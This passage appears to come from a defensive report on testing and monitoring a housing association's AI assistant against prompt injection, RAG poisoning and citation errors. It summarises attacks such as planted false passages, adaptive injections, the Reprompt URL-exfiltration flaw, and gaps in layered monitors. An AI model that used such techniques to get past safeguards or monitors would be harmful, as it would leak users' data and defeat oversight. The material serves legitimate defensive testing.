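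For these reasons, Abbas and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet use the method to flag citations. As with blocking harmful answers, the threshold depends on how bad each error is. If missing a claim made from memory is as bad as giving a false warning, flagging is worthwhile only when more than half of the flags are right, and the best result on any model was 45%. If a missed claim is five times as bad, one correct flag in six is enough. Even then, the largest reduction in the weighted total of errors was 46%, on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it required flagging 35% of all claims. Housing officers who saw a warning on every third claim would soon ignore them.

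### How Llama decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that determine whether it adds a citation. Their study concerns provenance, because they wanted to know whether the decision to cite depends on the model having used the document.

Researchers gave a model simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed how likely the model was to open a citation bracket rather than end the sentence with a full stop.

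Many components contributed to the model's decision about whether to cite. An important early step was matching names between the document and the question. If both mentioned Uganda, the model marked the word internally, and later layers used that mark in the decision. The model's representation of the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive factors.

This suggests the model may cite a passage largely because it is about the right subject, which would help explain why the models Abbas and colleagues tested cited claims from memory so readily. Van Dort and Heuss go further, claiming that the model can generate a citation through a process that runs in parallel with producing the answer. But they didn't map how the model produces the answer, so they can't show how far the two processes overlap. They also studied only one small model, mostly with one document at a time.

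Their results show that developers can influence when a model cites sources. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations in the simple test, and weakening a similar set removed nine of 13 unjustified ones. But on questions that needed several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

### Audits of deployed assistants

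The largest audit of citations in consumer products is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave in May and June 2025 to questions about the news. They found significant problems with sources in 31% of the answers, including claims that the cited source didn't support and sources that were missing or unverifiable. The rate was 72% for Google's Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

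In one case, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph*, which contained none of the information. The Radio France programme Gemini described was satire. The housing assistant could mislead an officer in the same way if it cited the tenancy manual but linked to a tenant's email.

All four companies have since changed their models, so the figures are a poor guide to the products on sale now. The broadcasters also have a stake in how assistants use their work, and they asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's content where possible. Still, the products differed fivefold on the same questions, which suggests that much of the problem lay in how each company built its assistant.

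Other audits give very different figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy of 40–80% for deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. The second benchmark's tasks came from real use of Perplexity, and its researchers graded answers on law and medicine most harshly. The audits used different questions and different definitions of a good citation, so their figures aren't comparable.

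These audits all measure support, or whether a source exists at all. None shows whether the assistant used the source it cited.

### Do users open the sources?

A citation protects users only if somebody checks it. The best available evidence on whether people do comes from the AI summaries that Google displays above its search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to share them. People clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

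Housing officers would probably check sources more often, because they have to answer for what they tell tenants, while many searches are idle questions. If they opened sources at the same rate, they would check only about 100 of the assistant's 10,000 answers a day. The association can measure the actual rate by counting clicks on its own links.

Opening a source doesn't always help either. van Dort and Heuss warn that people in dense, technical fields often can't judge a source, and refer to a 2024 audit of AI legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. An officer can check a notice period against the manual in seconds, but a tenant who gets a link to a housing statute may not be able to tell whether it supports the answer.

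### Tracing a false answer to a planted document

When someone reports a false answer, investigators need to find the document responsible, which an attacker may have planted. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system in which the user presses a feedback button to send the question and the wrong answer to software that searches the document store for the texts that caused the error. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes software that traces the answer to a passage and then to the exact characters responsible. If an attacker has added one false sentence to an otherwise accurate page, the owner can then delete the sentence and keep the page.

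Leave-one-out is weak against a common form of attack in which several passages make the same false claim. PoisonedRAG, for example, plants five false texts for each question. If several of them reach the prompt, removing any one leaves the others in place, so each scores near zero, as the two copies of the notice rule did. An investigator should therefore group the passages that make the false claim and remove them all at once.

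Some false answers are not caused by an attack. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) suggests asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the method attributes the error to the model's training. In the paper's tests, this correctly identified 97% of errors that no planted text had caused. But a planted document may repeat something false that the model also learned in training, and the method could then wrongly rule out that document as a source. The association should check the passages in the retrieval record even when the model repeats the mistake without them.

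*Who Taught the Lie?* acknowledges that attackers could also abuse the reporting system by reporting correct answers as false, so that the software removes legitimate documents. A disgruntled tenant, for example, could try to get the rule on rent arrears deleted. The software should only propose a deletion, and the document's owner should decide.

The value-substitution test works well for a single complaint, and it can be used even with a closed model because it needs only ordinary answers. Mr Novak, for example, gave four weeks' notice because the assistant was using an outdated section of the manual. The investigator can take the logged prompt, change "four weeks" to "five weeks" wherever it occurs, including in titles and earlier messages, and run it 20 times on the same version of the model. If nearly every answer is "five weeks", the answer depends on the text in the prompt. If the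 answers are still "four weeks", deleting the old section may not be enough. The new value should be plausible, since a model is less likely to repeat "90 weeks" regardless of which source it normally relies on.

### What a citation can promise

What the association can truthfully tell its officers about a citation depends on what its software has checked.

| Statement to users | What would make it true |
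|---|---|
| "The assistant was given this section." | The retrieval record shows the section in the prompt |
| "An automatic check found that this section supports the answer." | An entailment classifier passed the claim, and the association has measured how often it is wrong |
| "The answer comes from this section." | No routine check can establish this for text that the model wrote |

Many assistants list their citations under the heading "Sources", which readers may well take to mean that the answer came from the cited texts. "Check this answer against" would be a more accurate heading. A short note could add that the assistant read the cited sections but may also have drawn on its general training.

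For a few kinds of fact, such as notice periods and repair deadlines, the association's software can also copy the relevant sentence straight from the manual and display it above the model's explanation, with the edition and date. The source of that sentence is certain because no model wrote it. The search may still have found the wrong section, or an old edition like the one that misled Mr Novak's officer, but the officer can see both the rule and its date without opening a link.

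## Testing the safeguards and watching them in use

The housing association has chosen its permissions, content checks, link removal and retrieval records. Each can pass its own test and still fail in the finished assistant, because one control changes what the next one receives. The association therefore needs to test the whole system before officers use it, and keep watching it afterwards.

### The test procedure

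The team runs its test attacks on a copy of the assistant with fictional tenants, because a successful attack on the live one could leak real data.

1. It writes down what counts as success for the attacker and for the user.
2. It tests every path on its map separately.
3. It runs a fixed list of attacks to catch old faults that have come back.
4. It gives skilled testers full knowledge of the defences and a stated budget.
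5. It counts the legitimate tasks that the assistant completes in the same runs.
6. It repeats the tests after every change of model, prompt or document source.

Small differences in the first step can change the results greatly. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested software that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. One language model used as a check missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if passing an action to a human reviewer counted as stopping it, and 9.8% if it did not. The choice of how to count these actions reversed five of the study's conclusions. If nobody at the association will review drafts in the evening, a draft that waits for review shouldn't count as a success for the safeguard.

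Testing each path separately matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. If 10 of 30 attacks on one path succeed and all 270 attacks on the other paths fail, the overall success rate is 3.3%, but the rate on the weak path is 33%. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends looking at results for each task, repeating attempts, and adapting the attacks.

The fixed list should include published attacks, every attack that earlier testers found and every real incident. It takes few enough resources that the team can run it after each change. The team can check whether a change has made the assistant less useful by comparing its results on the same tasks before and after. Suppose 12 of 200 past requests that used to succeed now fail, and two that used to fail now succeed. If the change had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the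 time, so the team should look for a cause.

In the fourth step, testers get the system prompt, the safeguards' code and the detectors' scores. They might have five working days and 800 attempts on each path. The test report has to state these limits, because "no attack succeeded" means much less after one afternoon than after a week.

A model can also change without the team's knowledge. Yang found that a vendor served a different version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches of calls to one model. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was the model name returned with each call. The software should compare that name with the name of the tested version and raise an alert if they differ.

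### Choosing the testers

| Tester | Good at | Likely to miss | When to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Detecting the return of known faults | Anything new | After every change |
| Automated search | Trying hundreds of wordings | Faults that its score doesn't measure | Before release and after a change of model |
| People | Finding unexpected routes and misleading approval screens | Rare failures that need many attempts | Before release and once or twice a year |
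| Coding assistant with access to the code | Finding assumptions in the defence | Faults in parts whose code the team doesn't have | Whenever the defence's code changes |

*The Attacker Moves Second* and *AutoDojo* both found attacks that fixed lists had missed, which is good evidence for including an automated search. Human testers cost more, but they can notice that an approval screen hides part of an email. The Hacker News describes an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop that exploited users' trust in the confirmation prompts of two coding assistants. The association could test for this by mixing one hostile draft into a set of ordinary ones and asking officers to approve them without telling them it is there.

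A public competition can provide far more attacks by people than one organisation could pay for. NIST helped analyse one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to take over agents built on 13 models. The results can help the association choose a model, but they can't reveal a fault in its own link removal.

Coding assistants are a newer way to test defences. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop study, used assistants such as Claude Code to test DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants worked out each defence's logic from its code and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. In AgentDyn, DRIFT had kept the most utility among the designs that enforce rules outside the model, so a good result on one benchmark did not rule out a weakness that someone could find by reading the code. The association can run the same kind of test on its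 own code for little money, but so can an attacker if the defence is open source.

### Comparing defences on one platform

Published results are hard to compare because each team uses its own attacks, tasks and models. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a platform that puts all of these into a common format, so a tester can replace one defence with another and leave everything else unchanged. It measures attack success and utility together. Its planted texts are written to make the model do what a real attacker might want, such as adding a phishing link or telling the user that their subscription has expired.

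The table shows averages over 13 sets of tasks with a small model, Qwen3-4B. In the adaptive attack, a second small model rewrites the planted text based on the result of the previous attempt.

| Defence | Utility with no attack | Success of a standard fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 21% |
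| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| Prompt Guard | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| AttentionTracker | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 79% |

PISanitizer stops the fixed attack nearly every time without lowering utility, but the adaptive attack succeeds against it 86% of the time. AttentionTracker stops almost every attack, but it blocks so much harmless text that utility falls to 0–2% on the three sets that resemble the housing assistant's work. SecAlign++ protects best among the defences that leave the system usable, though it lowers utility by 16 points.

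The platform also reports average utility during the adaptive attack, but these averages look unreliable because they include a zero for every long-text set, even one where only 2% of attacks succeeded against SecAlign++. The zeros may represent missing measurements.

How well a defence works also depends on the task. Geng and colleagues found that PISanitizer cut attack success from 42% to 7% on AgentDojo but did not reduce it on WASP, a test with web pages (37% without it and 38% with it). When the planted text only stated a false fact, attacks succeeded 81% of the time with or without PIGuard. The association therefore needs a separate test for planted text that states a false repair deadline.

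The attacker's goal matters as much. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack in the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues, yet a plain planted request succeeded against GPT-5 70% of the time on one of PIArena's question sets. The models and tasks differ, but a system that refuses to send money to a stranger may still add an advertisement to a summary. PIArena is useful for shortlisting defences, but its developers acknowledge that its tasks may not reflect real use. The final choice should therefore depend on tests in the association's own assistant.

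### What a clean result shows

If testers make $n$ independent attempts on one path and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. After 300 failed attempts, that upper limit is 1%. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
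|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

These limits assume independent attempts. If the 300 attempts are ten attacks with 30 slight rewordings each, and all the rewordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the team has only ten independent results. The highest rate compatible with those results is about 26%.

The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test, so even 30,000 failed attempts can't show that a protected address will never leak.

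### When two checks miss the same attacks

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If they miss the same attacks, both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between:

$$P_{\text{both}} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. With two miss rates of 10%, this is $1\% + 9\% \times \rho$, so a correlation of 0.4 gives 4.6%.

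Some studies have measured how far real checks overlap. Yang used 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) used 731 malicious sessions to compare a scanner with a detector that draws on evidence from the operating system's core.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
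|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed text rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Scanner and operating-system detector | 84.1% and 7.8% | 6.6% | 6.7% |

The two language models checking actions together let through nearly five times as many dangerous ones as they would have if their errors were independent. Using models from different vendors didn't clearly help in Yang's tests. Pairing a language model with fixed rules worked better because the rules tended to miss different actions than the model did.

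But a check can miss different cases from other checks and still be of little use. In the third row, the scanner's misses were close to independent of the other detector's, yet adding it reduced missed sessions only from 57 to 49. Yang's rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions on cloud computing tasks they had not been written for.

A better score for one check may not improve the whole system. An extra set of rules cut the rule check's misses by 20%, but any three of the language models together would already have stopped every additional action it caught. Yang did not use an adaptive attacker and could not establish that the rules and models fail independently, so a determined attacker might still find text that gets past both.

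Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks by attackers who knew the defences, mainly on Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model. From separate tests of the safeguards, they predicted that attacks would get through a stack of six 47% of the time. The actual figure was 57%, compared with 65% for the strongest of the six alone. Four pairs that they assembled did no better than the stronger safeguard in each pair did alone.

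The seventh safeguard, a content classifier, let through 3% of attacks by itself, and adding the other six lowered this to 2%. When the researchers switched to a different method of attack with a thirtieth of the budget, the classifier let through 19%. Extra layers also increased wrongful refusals. Separate tests predicted that an assembled stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. Newer models and safeguards may do better, but these prediction errors are a good reason to attack and measure the assembled system.

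*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested two production injection detectors and found no sign that the attacks they missed were weaker against the main model than the ones they caught. The missed attacks succeeded 39–44% of the time, and the caught ones would have succeeded 37–46% of the time. The detectors let through 53–68% of the attacks that would work on the model. These results give little reason to expect that the main model will ignore the attacks that the association's detector misses.

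To measure how much its own checks overlap, the association can have every check score every test attack, even attacks that another check has already blocked. It can then count how many attacks would get through if it removed a given check. If removing the second language model would let no more attacks through, that model is adding cost and false alarms for no measured benefit.

The software also needs a rule for when checks disagree. Suppose two independent checks each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts. If the software blocks a text when either check flags it, it misses 1% of attacks and blocks about 2% of harmless texts. If it blocks only when both do, it misses 19% of attacks and blocks 0.01% of harmless texts. *WAInjectBench* (2025) describes the same trade-off for larger groups of detectors, where a majority vote reduces false alarms but catches fewer attacks.

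### Reprompt

A flaw in Microsoft's consumer version of Copilot shows how a safeguard can work in a simple test and fail in use. In January 2026 the security company Varonis described an attack that exploited the flaw, which began when a user clicked a genuine Microsoft link that an attacker had prepared. The link opened Copilot with the attacker's text already in the message box, and Copilot acted on it.

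Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) reports that Copilot's safeguard against leaking data through web addresses applied only to the first web request. In a demonstration, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address on its first attempt but sent it on the second. The attacker's server could then supply further instructions and collect the user's name, location and details of past conversations, even after the user closed the chat. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its first monthly security update of 2026, according to iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack*. Business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected.

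A tester who checked only first requests could have run 300 tests without a leak. The tester would then have estimated that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, although the safeguard offered no protection on the second request. More tests of the same kind would not have found the fault.

Varonis recommends that safeguards continue to apply to repeated actions, follow-up requests and regenerated answers. The housing association should test link removal in each of these cases and in streamed text, saved answers, draft emails and error messages. It should repeat the test after a user closes and reopens a chat.

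Because the later instructions came from the attacker's server, monitoring software on the user's computer could not identify the stolen data by inspecting the opening message. A log of every request leaving the assistant's own servers would have been more useful.

### What to watch for

An attacker will often need several attempts before one works. David C therefore recommends detecting and responding to failed tool calls, which may be early signs of an attack. He also advises working out what normal use looks like. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners have repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods, so the association will probably have to set its own thresholds from a few weeks of ordinary traffic.

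| Signal | Possible attack | Harmless explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several blocked tool calls after the model reads one document | The document contains planted instructions | A software fault or an incorrect permission | Remove the document from search and inspect it |
| Many nearly identical messages or incoming emails | Somebody is trying different wordings | A form letter, or an officer rephrasing a question after a poor answer | Compare the wordings and their senders |
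| One tenant's email retrieved for many officers and topics | Somebody wrote it to appear in unrelated searches | A major incident that affects a whole building | Remove it from search until somebody has read it |
| Fewer check results than answers | Some text is bypassing a check | A service failure | Hold back the answers that the check should cover |
| A request to an unknown web address | Data is leaving the system | A new, approved service | Block the address and preserve the record |

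Alerts work better if the software groups events by their source. Suppose the assistant normally has 20 blocked tool calls a day and raises an alert at 35. An attacker who causes ten more would bring the total to 30, too few to raise the alert. If the software counts blocked calls for each document instead, three from the same email in one day would stand out, and the retrieval record shows which email it was.

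The repairs manual will appear in hundreds of searches every day, so the association should set a separate limit for each type of document. A rule that flags any passage retrieved by 20 officers could be sensible for tenants' emails but useless for manuals.

The team also needs to know that the alerts still work. Once a day, the software can add a harmless test document that should trigger an alert. If no alert arrives, somebody investigates the monitoring system. This test checks the route from detection to notification, but it doesn't show that the system would detect a new kind of attack.

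### Who responds and what they switch off

Every alert needs a named person on duty who can act without waiting for a meeting. If officers create 500 drafts in an eight-hour day, a two-hour wait for permission to switch drafting off could mean another 125 drafts, while a ten-minute wait would mean about ten.

The association should have separate switches to turn off draft emails, tenancy records, web pages and tenants' emails, and one to turn off the whole assistant. If a hostile email appears, the person on duty can remove the mailbox from search while the assistant keeps answering policy questions from the manuals. Ordinary software, not an instruction to the model, has to enforce the switches. Each switch should also end sessions and requests that are already running.

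The person on duty then preserves the relevant records, and an investigator uses the passage's hash to find other answers the passage may have affected. The association corrects the fault, adds the attack to its fixed list and runs the tests before switching the function back on. Officers need another way to work in the meantime, such as direct access to the manuals and a standard email template. Otherwise the person on duty will be under pressure to restore the function too soon.

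### The acceptance sheet

The association records its release decision on one sheet. If a test fails for an outcome the association has ruled out entirely, the function stays off. For a risk the association can tolerate, the head of housing may accept the measured failure rate in writing until the next test. The dates below are deadlines, and a change of model, prompt or document source brings them forward.

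| Control | Test | Result needed | Owner | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interface removes links and images that the model wrote | Put a test link and image in first, repeated, regenerated and follow-up answers | Neither appears, and the test server receives no request | Interface developer | 2 November 2026 |
| The software sets the recipient of a draft and loads only that tenant's record | Make a test model ask for another recipient and another tenant's record | The software refuses every request | Lead engineer | 2 November 2026 |
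| Protected addresses stay out of the prompt | Ask about a fictional protected tenant from every staff account type, then inspect the finished prompts | No prompt contains the address or a note that reveals it | Data protection officer | 2 November 2026 |
| Policy answers use only the manuals | Add false deadlines to test emails and web pages, then ask 300 policy questions | No outside passage enters a prompt | Head of repairs | 16 November 2026 |
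| Sandwiching and MINE reduce the effect of planted text | Run the fixed list, then give testers five days on answers that use outside text | No new failures on the fixed list, and the head of housing accepts the testers' success rate | Security lead | 11 January 2027 |
| The content check blocks unlawful eviction advice | Check 100 harmful and 500 harmless answers that officers have labelled | It catches at least 90 harmful answers and blocks no more than 25 harmless ones | Head of housing | 7 December 2026 |
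| The assistant remains useful with all safeguards on | Repeat 200 past requests | It completes at least 180, with no unexplained fall since the last test | Service manager | 2 November 2026 |
| The software removes old editions | Search for an unusual phrase from every withdrawn document | The search finds none of them | Head of repairs | 2 November 2026 |
| Retrieval records identify what the model read | Choose 20 recent answers at random and reconstruct their prompts | The investigator can identify every passage and version | Internal auditor | 7 December 2026 |
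| Staff can switch off drafting | Hold an unannounced drill | New drafts and open sessions stop within ten minutes | Duty manager | 16 November 2026 |
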